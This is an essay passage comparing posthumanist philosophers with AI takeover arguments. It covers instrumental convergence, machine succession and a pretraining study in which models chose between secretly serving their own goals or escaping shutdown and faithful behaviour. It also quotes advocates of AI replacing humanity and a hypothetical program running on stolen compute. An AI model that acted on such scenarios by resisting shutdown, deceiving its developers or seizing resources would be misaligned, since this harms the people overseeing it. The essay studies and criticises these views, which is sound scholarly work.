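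The objection has some force against Omohundro and rather less against Bostrom. Bostrom doubts that every intelligent agent has reason to remove all its inconsistencies, because an agent loses little by keeping them if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. He also suggests that advanced programs might swap memories and skills so freely that they would form a "functional soup" rather than a society of persons. His argument depends on goals that persist and guide action, and a system can have such goals without being a self-contained individual. Finding out whether the machines that companies build have such goals requires studying those machines rather than the history of humanism.

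### A crown that few people wore

Ferrando next asks which humans are supposed to be losing the crown, a detail missing from the fairy tale. She says many people cannot lose it, because racism and sexism kept them from ever having a meaningful share in political life.

The posthumanist answer is a good reply to talk of "our" control. The open letter of 2023 asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but most people have never controlled it. If a machine takeover only changed who ruled them, they might reasonably want to know who the new rulers would be before objecting.

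But Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about death, not loss of rank. A machine that takes farmland for its own purposes can also kill people who have never had a vote, and they would probably have fewer ways to escape than people who held power. Soares argues in his post that a machine indifferent to sentient life would destroy all the sentient life that began on Earth, not only humans. A posthumanist who cares about whales and wetlands therefore has at least as much reason to worry as a humanist.

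### Competition and dependence

In *The Art of Being Posthuman*, Ferrando also denies that humans and machines compete in evolution. Some people in the technology industry believe they do. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats a New York Times account of a conversation between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed.

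Ferrando makes a fair point against Page. Humans and machines do not belong to one breeding population, and evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the winner of a struggle is the best in any sense that people should welcome. But two parties can compete for land or electricity without evolution being involved, just as a town and an aluminium smelter may both need the same river. Omohundro uses evolution only as a comparison. He says that natural selection removes only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, whereas a machine that examines its own design could look for weaknesses that no rival has found yet.

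Ferrando argues that AI has in many ways already taken over. Most people now could not survive without electricity and complex machines, and AI runs through the systems that supply food and other resources. She cites the May 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network, as a sign of how vulnerable this dependence makes people. People look at their phones constantly and come to feel that they exist because others see them online, while brokers sell their data, mostly without asking. She wants people to notice this situation now, rather than accept it or wait for a superintelligence to arrive.

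She uses "takeover" in a different sense from Bostrom's. The dependence she describes is real, but it could exist even if no machine pursued a goal that its owners had not chosen, just as a city depends completely on its water supply, which has no goals.

Her observation also makes the fourth premise more plausible, though she presumably didn't intend that. People who say that we could always pull the plug are imagining a machine that nobody needs. If hospitals and food distribution run on it, switching it off will hurt people at once, and those in charge will hesitate even if the machine does nothing to stop them.

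### Does fear create the enemy?

Ferrando's last argument is the only one that evidence can test directly. She warns that stories which cast AI as the enemy may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Her example is Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Musk co-founded in 2016. Here, people who fear machines conclude that they must become machines themselves. Musk has said that people risk becoming the house pets of AI unless they can connect their brains to computers. Futuribles' *L'Homme augmenté* (2024) similarly describes him as presenting such an interface as the only way to avoid domination by machines.

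She accepts the devices themselves. Electrodes deep in the brain already help some people with Parkinson's disease or treatment-resistant depression. But she objects to making fear the reason for adopting them, and to giving companies access to brain activity when they have handled less intimate data so badly. Her example of this mishandling is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a firm used personal data to target voters psychologically.

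Neuralink shows that fear can drive a questionable project, but an implant that leaks its owner's data is not the hostile superintelligence Musk feared. OpenAI would have been a better example. Musk helped found it in 2015, partly because he worried about what Google might build, and it became one of the leading builders of the kind of system he feared. This does not show that the fear was mistaken, since frightened people may have chosen a bad remedy for a real danger.

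Ferrando's warning also has a more literal form, which she did not discuss. Language models learn from text that includes much writing about murderous machines, so they might learn to behave like those machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and changing only the text about AI in their training data. Training had two stages, the first on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second on 50 billion.

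They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad option always offered an advantage, such as more resources or escape from shutdown, so the questions test for roughly the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and similar material about AI safety, and generated thousands of artificial documents about each scenario, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to those questions.

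| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture of web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| The usual mixture, plus about 1% documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual mixture, plus about 1% documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that hostile stories make hostile models is weak. When Tice and colleagues added extra documents about bad AIs to a model's training, its rate of bad choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent on the questions the documents covered and did not change on the others. The higher rate is about what random choice between the two options would produce. The effect also reversed after they gave all four of their models the same further training in helpful and safe conversation. The model trained on the extra documents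 then chose badly less often than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, some of the harm persisted when they added such documents only late in the original training.

The results of removing discussion of AI support Ferrando somewhat better, since the rate fell by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed general discussion of AI along with the villains, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the villains.

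Good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and lasted through the additional training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. These were small models answering one question at a time, and training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points. Choosing the decent option on paper also doesn't show that a model would behave decently with real power.

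Even so, the result favours writing about the danger over keeping quiet about it. The documents that worked so well often described an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. Whoever writes such a document has to know what the harmful action is and why a machine might take it, which is the sort of thing Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about.

### Whose intentions?

Ferrando thinks the enemy may turn out to be the human intentions behind AI rather than the AI itself. Algorithms with racist or sexist biases reflect the society that produced them, and the trade in personal data exists because companies profit from it. She also agrees with Musk that the world needs a body to oversee the development of superintelligence, so on that point she is closer to the people she criticises than her talk of fairy tales suggests.

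Ferrando's argument is sound for harms that somebody chose or could have prevented by caring more. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a company that means well but still fails because its methods do not let it decide what the machine will end up pursuing. To answer them, Ferrando would have to explain how developers can get their good intentions into the machine, which she does not attempt in her essay.

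## Machines as strangers or successors

David Roden, the philosopher behind speculative posthumanism, doubts that we could tell a good machine from a bad one. Ferrando and the people she criticises both assume that we could, though they disagree about the danger. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues that technology might produce beings so unlike us that nobody can say beforehand whether making them would be good or bad. He claims only that this could happen, and does not predict it or suggest that the new beings would be better than people.

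Roden starts from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, and so on without limit. Roden assumes much less. His strangers might come from artificial intelligence, synthetic biology or altered brains, and they need not be cleverer than us. He imagines descendants who share thoughts directly and lose language because they no longer need it. They might then lose the kind of belief that a sentence can express. They would have gained one ability and lost another, and it is unclear whose standards we could use to rank the result.

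### The wide human

Roden treats a posthuman as something that has stopped being human, so he needs an account of the human. He distinguishes the narrow human, which is the species *Homo sapiens*, from the "wide human", which is people plus everything that exists through its role in human society, including cities, languages, pets and toothbrushes. This account doesn't list essential human properties such as rationality. A thing belongs to the wide human as long as it depends on this network of people and things to keep functioning and contributes something to it. People depend on the network too. For example, nobody could do long division without numerals and methods that other people passed on.

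Descent is wide as well. A wide descendant is anything that a technical process produces from some part of the wide human, or from an earlier wide descendant, so a program can be our descendant as much as a baby can. The disconnection thesis then states that a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if one of two conditions holds:

1. It has ceased to belong to the wide human as a result of technical alteration.
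2. It is a wide descendant of a being that has done so.

In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise every shipwreck and dead mobile phone would count as posthuman. An agent in his minimal sense only has to maintain itself by using the world around it, and need not be a person or have a conscience.

A robot that vacuums an office belongs to the wide human, because a company built it, its owner charges and repairs it, and it would not exist if nobody wanted clean floors. If the owner throws it away, it loses its role but does nothing further, so it still has not disconnected.

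A program that sells translations, rents servers with its earnings and pays technicians to replace failed disks would look far more independent than the robot, and it might even have purposes that nobody gave it. But it would not have disconnected, because it would still need customers, power stations, chip factories and banks that honour its payments, much as a self-employed translator does. It would disconnect only if it, perhaps together with other machines, could generate the power, make the chips and build its own successors without us. Roden wrote in 2013 that no current AI had disconnected, because people build and maintain these systems and other human artefacts power them, and this is still true.

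The definition is less clear about a program that stops translating and runs on stolen computing power. In 2013, Roden described disconnection as gaining the capacity to function and replicate outside the human network, which this program cannot do. In 2018, he wrote that a robot is a wide human as long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist, and the program no longer has any. So it has disconnected by the later wording but not by the earlier. The earlier wording seems better, because the program would soon stop running if the people it steals from disappeared.

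Disconnection is also different from a takeover. A machine that ruled humanity but needed people to run its power stations would still belong to the wide human. A self-copying probe that left the solar system for good would have disconnected without hurting anyone.

### The posthuman impasse

Roden argues, for several reasons, that nobody can judge posthumans beforehand. He defines them only by their independence from us, so we cannot deduce from the definition what they would be like. Many different technologies might produce them, and the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working model. He also expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that people could not infer it from the start of the process and would have to let the process run. In his example, the grammar of programming languages rests on the work of nineteenth-century logicians such as Boole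 and Frege, but no forecaster of their time could have predicted the computer industry from that work.

Even a good description of a posthuman might not help us evaluate it. Most of our ethics concerns beings that can suffer, or whose lives can go well or badly for them. Vinge speculated that minds with very rich connections between them might have no lasting self. It is hard to say what respecting such a being's autonomy would involve.

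Roden's most extreme case is the "hyperplastic", an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. If mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other, a hyperplastic could not work out what it would believe or want after altering itself. Roden concludes that it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, and that we could not use them to interpret it. This conclusion is doubtful, because people learn from experience that coffee keeps them awake without deriving this from chemistry, and a hyperplastic could similarly try a change on a copy of itself and watch what the copy did. Roden presents the hyperplastic as an ideal limit that may be impossible in worlds like ours.

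Roden thinks people might learn to understand posthumans once they exist, perhaps with help from intermediate beings that can think in both human and posthuman ways. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) had compared posthumans to Kant's thing-in-itself, the reality beyond any possible human experience. By 2013 he had dropped the idea that they are beyond understanding in principle, because this would require a fixed limit on human thought, and such a limit would be a human essence.

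This leads to a dilemma that Roden calls the posthuman impasse. If our technology might produce posthumans, we have a duty to consider whether that would be good, but we cannot evaluate them until they exist, or nearly exist. Roden resolves this by accepting that people who want to make this judgement have an interest in helping to create posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves, where that would make posthumans easier to understand.

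An obvious objection is that this is reckless under the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to do something that might cause great harm to show that it is safe. Roden replies that the strictest version would forbid almost every technical decision, including giving up a technology, because all of them have uncertain long-term effects. A milder version would require some evidence of danger before anyone takes precautions, and he thinks this evidence will appear only when disconnection is already close. A review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares our position to that of travellers who may notice a bridge only after crossing it.

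Roden is right that a ban on all uncertainty would be useless, but his positive conclusion is much weaker. Wanting to know what a virus does is no reason to release it. He does say that disconnection might come gradually, which suggests taking a small step, studying the result and then deciding again. That works only while people can still stop the process, and an agent that no longer needs them may prevent them from doing so.

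He also gives too little weight to the difference between judging a stranger's life and judging its effects on us. By his own definition, an agent maintains itself by exploiting its surroundings, so it must get energy and materials from them. The argument from instrumental convergence is meant to predict this need even in agents whose goals nobody knows. We could know that a posthuman taking our farmland would be bad for us without knowing whether its existence was worthwhile.

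*How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, from The Intrinsic Perspective, accepts Roden's premise that our moral judgements become less reliable as future civilisations become less like us, but draws the opposite conclusion. It is unclear, for example, what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. The essay argues that we should therefore value the future only while it remains recognisably human. This is a clear policy, but the essay presents it as an axiom, so it gives readers who think an unfamiliar mind might matter as much as ours no reason to change their view.

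### Four arguments against the stranger

Many critical posthumanists think that Roden's question rests on a mistake. He answers four of their arguments, and considers all of them unsound.

The anti-humanist argument, which builds on Hayles's criticism of the self-owning individual, is that people who expect superior machines to succeed us are still thinking in terms of a self that never existed. Roden accepts the criticism of the self but denies that it rules out successors. If shifting systems of language, bodies and tools produce human selves, as Hayles and the French philosophers she draws on hold, then those systems might one day produce something other than human selves.

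The technogenesis argument is that humans and their tools have always shaped one another, so intelligent machines are nothing new. The philosopher Andy Clark calls the arrival of such machines "just one more move in an ancient game", and thinks that anyone who sees this will stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden agrees that humans and their tools have shaped one another in the past. Early dairy farmers, for example, created conditions that favoured people who could digest milk as adults, unintentionally changing their descendants' bodies. But if such a process helped turn other primates into humans, there is no guarantee that it will go on producing only humans.

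According to the materiality argument, minds depend on living bodies, and people who imagine posthumans treat minds as bodiless information. This is a fair complaint about Moravec's brain-copying surgeon. But Roden does not define disconnection by mind-copying or any other technique, and a posthuman could have any kind of body. The argument even supports his view, because if bodies shape minds, a swarm of mobile processors with no single body to perceive from should have a mind very different from ours.

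The anti-essentialist argument is that there is no human essence, so there is nothing a posthuman could lack. Roden replies that, on one common account in biology, two species are separate because their members do not interbreed, and neither needs an essence. He similarly treats the wide human as one large individual with parts, and becoming posthuman means ceasing to be one of those parts. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this answer convincing, and it does meet the objection as stated.

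All four replies defend the possibility of disconnection, but none gives a reason to think it more likely. In 2018 Roden also conceded to his critics that his own arguments threaten the idea of the wide human, which may be one more way of putting "us" at the centre. He also wrote that he has no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, which is a serious weakness because the main attraction of his thesis was that it offered a clear test.

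In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the German theorist Stefan Herbrechter separates talk about the posthuman, a figure who comes after us, from thinking that comes after humanism. He assigns to transhumanism the belief that technology, and AI in particular, is replacing humans, and treats it as a separate subject. Critical posthumanists ask where figures like the posthuman come from and what hopes and anxieties people project onto them.

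This fits the transhumanists but not Roden, who calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse the two views, because he never claims that posthumans would be an improvement. Critical posthumanists are free to choose their subject, but Herbrechter also writes that humans must now decide in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, human and nonhuman. Surely one of those decisions is whether to build machines that could exist without any of them.

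### People who welcome an heir

Roden does not say we should hope for strangers. Writers who do hope that machines will take our place usually describe them as heirs. Moravec called them our "mind children". They would inherit human culture without human genes, and he expected people eventually to fade away as ageing parents do.

Other supporters are less tender. The British philosopher Nick Land is an accelerationist. Orange Pill Wiki's *Technological Transcendence* describes accelerationists as seeing the human condition as the constraint and faster AI as the means of escaping it. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to prevent it. He thought the war might kill billions of people, but still leaned towards the Cosmists because he considered creating such beings so important.

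The most prominent recent supporter is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He is still trying to build such machines. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

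In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because no government or consensus directs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He allowed that the successors might be augmented humans rather than machines.

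The first step is weaker than it looks, because there was no world government in 1987 either, yet states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrict because it is worth far more to its makers, but an agreement would still be possible. Even a sound argument for inevitability would give nobody a reason to be pleased. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a machine to rule over us permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, only better than everyone dying.

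Sutton has a reason to be pleased. According to *Richard Sutton Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of the interview, he sees a transition from a world of things that replicate to one of designed intelligence. People have always made new minds by having children, without knowing how a mind works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it in new ways and at new speeds. But a researcher may understand a learning method thoroughly and still not know what a system trained with it will pursue, which was Soares's complaint about current systems.

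Sutton's answer is to raise machines well. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い* ("Human-Level Intelligence Is Closer Than You Think, According to the Man Who Taught AI to Learn"), he says we should think of AI as children who will become independent, not as tools or slaves. Children who see compassion and fairness adopt those values, and he expects AI to do the same. He warns that if we treat machines as enemies, we may build systems with every reason to resist us. The results of Tice and colleagues give this a little support, since their small models made better choices after training on text about well-behaved AIs. But children are born with human brains and feelings, which their parents don't have to design. Parents also don't expect their grown children to take what they own.

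A broader argument for succession is that machines would be superior to humans. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reports that the podcaster Daniel Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro also cites the physicist Max Tegmark's account of machines as "Life 3.0", which can redesign both its hardware and its software, whereas humans can redesign only what they learn. Shapiro used to believe in the case for succession and now rejects the conclusion, but finds no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines.

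There probably is none, but being better at a task does not give anyone the right to replace people who are worse at it. Tegmark himself co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for the pause in 2023. Bostrom's sand-counting machine could also be far more intelligent than we are, but a universe full of such counting would be a poor inheritance. Roden's reviewer similarly argues that a being might reflect and deliberate better than any human and still lack moral motivation or feeling.

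In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviewed Sutton for a series about what would make a successor "worthy", so he presumably recognises that some successors would not be. Anyone who wants a worthy successor has to describe one and check that the machine fits the description before people give up their place to it. If Roden is right, nobody can complete that check in advance, and the people who stepped aside could not correct a mistake.

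## Machines as partners in cognition

N. Katherine Hayles writes mostly about machines that still need people, such as the software that runs power grids and trades shares. She thinks people already share the work of cognition with these machines, and in her 1999 book she made a similar point about a ship's crew and its instruments. In *Unthought* (2017) and *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she explains what "cognition" would have to mean for a bacterium or a computer to have any.

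### Cognition without consciousness

In *Unthought*, Hayles uses "cognition" to mean "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Punday (2018), in *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, explains that Hayles reserves "thinking" for high-level reasoning, which often uses language. Cognition, as she defines it, is much broader and does not require consciousness.

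Much of human cognition is nonconscious in her sense. She told Damiani that nobody has to think about how to sit in a chair or bring a fork to the mouth. Nonconscious processes handle these things and pass some of what they pick up to consciousness. If consciousness ignores a signal, it dies out after about half a second. Nonconscious cognition differs from Freud's unconscious, which consists of material that a conscious mind has repressed. Nonconscious cognition evolved before consciousness, and the two are in constant contact.

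For Hayles, a thing must have at least two options to count as interpreting. Otherwise one event simply causes the next. These options do not require free will. A tree that moves its leaves to catch more sun is carrying out a genetic programme, but the programme allows for more than one position, and the light determines which one the leaves take. A rock slide has no such options, and neither does a glacier, which cannot pick a shady valley over a sunny plain.

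| Case | What it responds to | What it does | Cognitive, for Hayles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Traces of food or poison | Moves towards the one and away from the other | Yes |
| Deciduous tree | Falling temperatures in autumn | Withdraws its sap, so that the leaves drop | Yes, minimally |
| Satellite-docking software | Camera images | Works out where the satellite is and plans an approach | Yes |
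| Glacier or rock slide | Gravity and the slope | Goes where they take it | No |

The tree also shows what Hayles means by "meaning". She borrows from biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, in which a sign connects something present with something absent. The tree responds to present cold by preparing for a winter that has not yet arrived. Such an interpretation can be wrong, as when a predator follows a bird that is pretending to have a broken wing.

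Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, discusses satellite-docking software from a 2005 engineering paper. The software first estimates the satellite's position and orientation from images. It then builds a symbolic description of the scene and interprets it using stored knowledge of how such scenes change. Finally, it makes a plan, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. People design and oversee the system, but in space it has to operate on its own.

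### Is the definition too broad?

Hayles uses Terrence Deacon and Wendy Wheeler's account of signs, but both deny that computers have any cognition. Deacon argues that organisms generate the constraints that govern them, whereas programmers impose a computer's constraints from outside. He writes that a finished computation has produced only a physical rearrangement of the device. Wheeler adds that a machine cannot choose its inputs and has no feeling body.

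Hayles calls this "biologism", by which she means applying to computers reasoning that holds only for organisms. Living things had to be autonomous to exist, but computers develop through their partnership with people, so she sees no reason to require autonomy before calling them cognitive. Against Deacon, she says that the cognitive work computers now do would arguably take all 7.4 billion of us working full time, and that even then some of it would be beyond us.

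The head count is a poor argument, because it measures how useful computers are. Cranes and lorries also do more work than the whole human race could do by hand, and nobody thinks they interpret anything. Her point about autonomy is better. If a tree's choices count even though they come from its genes, it is not obvious why a computer's choices shouldn't count just because they come from a programmer.

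But on this reply, a great many things count as cognizers. A thermostat registers the temperature and selects one of two actions, and it will select the wrong one if somebody puts a lamp next to it, so it seems to meet every condition in the definition. Hayles can accept this, because she treats cognition as a spectrum, with plants and simple programs near the bottom and humans, other primates and some other mammals near the top. A thermostat would then be a very slight cognizer, which is odd but not a problem for her account.

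Hayles is less convincing when she describes very simple systems in rich mental terms. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2019) discusses "Taroko Gorge", a short program by the poet Nick Montfort that generates an endless nature poem by picking words at random from lists of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. She grants that the program doesn't understand the words, but she also writes that the computer has beliefs (that the screen will respond to its commands), desires (to fulfil the program's functions) and intentions (to run the code). Nothing the computer does calls for these terms, and by the same standard a washing machine would have beliefs and desires too.

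Hayles excludes glaciers from cognition, and in calling a bacterium cognitive she does not claim that it experiences anything. Her position therefore differs from panpsychism, which holds that all matter has mind or experience. Some readers still take her to find minds everywhere. Larsen (2026), *Bacteria to AI*, is a review with the same title as her book, and the journal that published it introduced it by referring to the "panpsychic realities" of her views.

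Hayles's definition helps locate where selection between options happens in a large system, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the outcome matters to whatever does the selecting. In *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (2018), a dialogue with the theorist Tony Sampson, she says that survival is the ground level of meaning for living things. Computers have no equivalent, so she needs another basis for meaning in their case.

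### The integrated cognitive framework

In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) proposes an integrated cognitive framework for comparing human cognition with that of all other living things and some computing devices. The framework makes no predictions. Each cognizer has its own umwelt, and none sees the world objectively. A computer's umwelt includes its clock, its layers of code and the procedures it runs. Once engineers add sensors, it also includes some of the computer's surroundings.

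Hayles compares organisms with computers through two "Great Inversions". In the first, design and purpose replace the drive to survive and reproduce. Computers lack that drive, so Hayles ties the meaning of their states to what somebody designed them to do. The second concerns the order in which abilities appeared. Organisms had to cope with an uncertain world from the start, and humans developed abstract symbols only much later. Computers began with symbols, which are built into their most basic circuits, and engineers have had to develop flexibility from there.

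She makes these comparisons for a political reason. People have long believed that their superior cognition entitles them to use the planet as they like, and she regards this belief as a main cause of the ecological crisis. She recommends that people practice reversing their frame of reference. For example, researchers who put digital sensors in a forest usually treat the forest as data inside a computer system, but they could equally treat the sensors as a small addition to the forest, which is itself a sort of analog computer. She told Damiani that these two frames lead to very different ethical demands.

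Larsen likes the framework but was disappointed by the end of the book. She had expected Hayles to explain how the umwelts of cells, animals, machines and people fit together and how people could work across them, but the last chapter closes with a discussion of Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future*. This is a serious gap in a framework described as integrated. When a forest and a data centre need the same water, knowing that each has its own point of view or purpose helps, but somebody still has to decide which one gets it.

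### Who does what in gene editing

Hayles calls a working partnership a "cognitive assemblage", a shifting group of people, other organisms and machines through which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. Energy and materials also pass through it, but the cognizers direct them. One such assemblage includes a piloted military drone, its operator, the commanders and the lawyers who advise them.

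Gene editing with CRISPR involves people, bacteria and computers. In *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Catherine Bowden explains that Hayles treats it as joint human and bacterial cognition.

1. A virus gets into a bacterium, which copies a short piece of the virus's DNA into its own. Larsen compares the stored pieces to a "most wanted" database.
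2. If the virus returns, the bacterium makes a guide from the stored piece and attaches it to a cutting enzyme, Cas9. Where the guide matches the DNA of the intruder, Cas9 cuts it.
3. Researchers choose a human gene that they want to change and make a guide to match that gene instead. Software searches the rest of the genome for other places where the enzyme might cut by mistake.
4. Cas9 finds the chosen gene and cuts it. The cell repairs the break, and the researchers use the repair to disable or correct the gene.

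In the first two steps, the bacterium detects foreign DNA, interprets it as a sign of a virus that may come back, and acts on that sign. In the third step, the software interprets the genome, and people decide what to change and whether the risk is acceptable. Hayles concludes that the achievement is partly the bacterium's, and Bowden agrees that neither side could have managed it alone.

The fourth step is a problem for this reading because it need not involve any bacteria. Researchers can add the enzyme and a laboratory-made guide themselves. An enzyme fitting one molecule against another is a material process, and Hayles classes material processes, such as glaciers, as noncognitive. It seems more accurate to say that researchers used a mechanism that bacteria had evolved, much as a shoemaker uses a cow's hide. Hayles is right that scientists did not invent the mechanism, but the bacteria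 took no part in the decision to edit a human gene.

Automated share trading is a better example of people and machines sharing cognition at the same time. Punday describes Hayles's chapter on it in *Unthought*. People write the trading programs and choose their purpose. The programs then read the market and decide on each trade in milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in. They respond to other firms' programs as well as to human traders. Hayles compares the result to a swarm and doubts that regulation could solve the problems it causes.

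Punday finds this too pessimistic. He points out that in 2016 both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton proposed a tax that would have reduced such trading. His argument is stronger, because a legislator does not need to react within a millisecond to make millisecond trading less profitable, and by Hayles's own definition legislators can also belong to the assemblage.

### A symbiosis that can include parasites

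Technosymbiosis is the mutual dependence of humans, other organisms and computing devices. In *Technosymbiosis*, Hayles (2023) offers it as a better metaphor for our relations with AI. She told The Good Robot that biologists use "symbiosis" for two species that live in close contact. For example, an egret that eats the insects on a cow's back helps the cow and gets a meal. The biological term also covers parasitism, in which one species gains at the other's expense. Hayles allows for that possibility in her own term, though she mostly uses it in a positive sense.

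Even a symbiosis that benefits both sides makes each vulnerable. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles asks what would happen if every computer burned out tomorrow. Cars, lorries, trains and aircraft would stop, and so would food deliveries. Power, water, telephones and markets would fail soon afterwards. She thinks perhaps most people now alive would die.

In an article for IAI News, Hayles connects this dependence with an idea from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They noticed that after a major transition in evolution, things that used to reproduce independently can often do so only as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, once lived on their own. People can still have children without computers, but Hayles argues that developed societies can no longer reproduce themselves at their present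 scale without them. She expects the evolution of humans and of AI to be completely entwined from now on, unless the environment collapses.

Roden would agree that people and machines depend on each other now, but he asks whether machines might one day stop needing us. Hayles's comparison with mitochondria suggests that they would not, since mitochondria never regained their independence. But the two cases differ. A mitochondrion cannot live alone because it lost most of the genes it would need over a very long time. Machines have never been able to maintain themselves, and engineers are trying to make them more able to do so.

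### Why she keeps the individual

Hayles thinks shared cognition still leaves room for individuals, though Haraway's "sympoiesis" leaves less. Besides her argument from evolution, Hayles gave Damiani an example from Tolstoy. When Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, all the microbes that live in her die too. Because her death is a disaster for them, Hayles reasons, the decision must have been Anna's.

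The example shows that a person can act against the interests of her microbes. It does not rule out their influence on her, and Hayles does not claim that it does. She wants a middle position in which people act sometimes as individuals and sometimes as "holobionts", hosts together with everything that lives in them.

She takes the same approach to liberal humanism. She thinks its ideals of reason, free will and individuality need rethinking because most cognition is not conscious reasoning and because people now make decisions together with machines. She also cites the historian Lisa Lowe, who argued that the freedoms of middle-class English people depended on the servitude of others on plantations. But Hayles thinks it would be silly to deny that humans have abilities no other species has. She told The Good Robot that only humans write symphonies, prove theorems and build telescopes. AI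 systems now prove theorems too, but her comparison is with other species. Humans are also the only species that could act on a global scale to prevent an ecological collapse.

Hayles wants to keep humanism's high opinion of human abilities and attach duties to it. Larsen quotes her proposal that people should see themselves as guardians, responsible for the welfare of all cognitive beings, "biological as well as technical". This is much closer to humanism than most critical posthumanists would like, since a guardian has authority over a ward. Hayles could reply that people have this power whether they want it or not, which is true, and that it is better to admit it.

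### Why neural networks are different

The hosts of The Good Robot suggested to Hayles that software is never wholly knowable, a little like a living thing. She disagreed, saying that software is overwhelmingly predictable and that "we would be in serious trouble" if it were not. Her one exception is neural networks. While a network trains, the numbers that govern its behaviour change in response to the data, independently of what the programmers first wrote. She describes it as an analog system running on a digital computer, because those numbers can vary by small degrees, whereas a digital switch is either on or off.

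Hayles's example in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games. She writes that it played like a beginner after three hours and could pursue long-term goals after 19. After 70 hours it beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had studied human games, by 100 games to none. She adds that people can hardly ever reconstruct everything that happened inside such a system, and that in this sense the computer "knows" more than they do.

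Hayles also says that engineers deliberately made these networks unpredictable by copying a feature of life. This is doubtful, because engineers want a network that performs well, and most would like to predict its behavior better.

She also creates a difficulty for the comparison with life by following the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, who argue that evolution is unpredictable in a way that physical systems are not. Scientists can list the variables of a physical system such as the weather in advance, and so describe every state it could be in, even if they cannot tell which one comes next. Nobody can make such a list for evolution, because organisms keep creating new places to live. Once a fish has a lung with some water in it, for instance, a worm might evolve to live in the water.

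A neural network's unpredictability is more like the weather's. Its designers fix how many adjustable numbers it has, and every state that ordinary training could reach is some setting of those numbers. Nobody knows which setting training will produce, but that is the less radical kind of unpredictability. Hayles could reply that nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a network or all the ways it will affect them. The whole assemblage, of which the network is only a part, would then be unpredictable in the stronger sense.

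In her BSLS review, Bowden found the discussion of GPT-3 in *Bacteria to AI* slightly dated, and Hayles told Damiani that parts of the book were already obsolete. Hayles argues in the book that language models create meaning from the relations between words. Her distinction between software that people write and software that they train has aged better, because it does not depend on what any particular model can do.

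### Why she expects machines to turn on us

James Lovelock, the British environmental scientist, imagined future machines that would write their own code and be "entirely free of human commands". He thought they would still want our help in keeping the Earth cool. On the blog The Page 99 Test, Hayles calls this hope "wistful". Because people have caused global warming, she doubts that intelligent machines would want them as partners. It is far more likely, she writes, that the machines would "try to exterminate humans as soon as possible". She admits that prediction is risky and moves on to what is already known.

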